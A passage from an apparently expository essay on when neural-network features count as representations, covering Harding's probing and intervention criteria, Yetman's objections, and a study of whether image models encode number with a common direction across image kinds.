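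A successful probe meets only the first. For the second, Harding requires an intervention that reduces the information but otherwise leaves the vector unchanged, and that makes the output worse. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so the intervention has to defeat every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for them. If $G$ is the set of those probes, $a$ the intervention and $H$ the uncertainty of a probe's prediction, the condition is

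$$H\bigl(g(a(h))\bigr) > H\bigl(g(h)\bigr) \quad \text{for every } g \in G$$

Removing one probe's direction is only guaranteed to defeat that probe. LEACE comes much closer to defeating every plausible probe if those probes are all linear, which Harding treats as a reasonable but open assumption.

The third criterion concerns errors. Suppose a network mistakes a round wall clock for a wheel and labels the image "car". If its wheel feature is active on the clock, and switching that feature off corrects the label, we can reasonably say the feature misrepresented the clock. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same three criteria and interprets misrepresentation as the possibility of such interventions.

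Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this criterion. He argues that a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself, because the result also depends on the algorithm that uses it. For example, a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every other road. Yetman instead requires that the system can use the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the internal state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

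Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A city map should help explain journeys between any two points, and likewise a wheel feature should matter in more than one task. This is a demanding standard for a frozen self-supervised network, which has no single task. In BERT, phrase boundaries mattered slightly when the word was hidden but not when it was visible, which is a good reason to name the task when reporting an experiment. But if a feature matters for only one task, "concept" is probably too strong a word for it. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) used different criteria, and its models met several but failed those concerning causality.

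People also expect a concept to apply to things that look different. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether 46 image networks, including DINOv3 and MAE, represent number this way. For each kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, they paired similar vectors for "two" and "three" and checked whether the differences between them pointed in a common direction. They then checked whether the direction from one kind of image fitted another.

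| Change | Direction found within one kind of image | Direction shared between two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |

Each percentage is the share of tests in which the directions agreed better than they did for random pairs of images. A direction for "three" among raised fingers may therefore be unrelated to the one among digits, and a "wheel" direction learned from cars might fail on bicycles. Sonthalia and colleagues used whole-image vectors and made no interventions, so their results do not show how patch tokens encode parts, or whether later layers treat two different directions for "three" in the same way.
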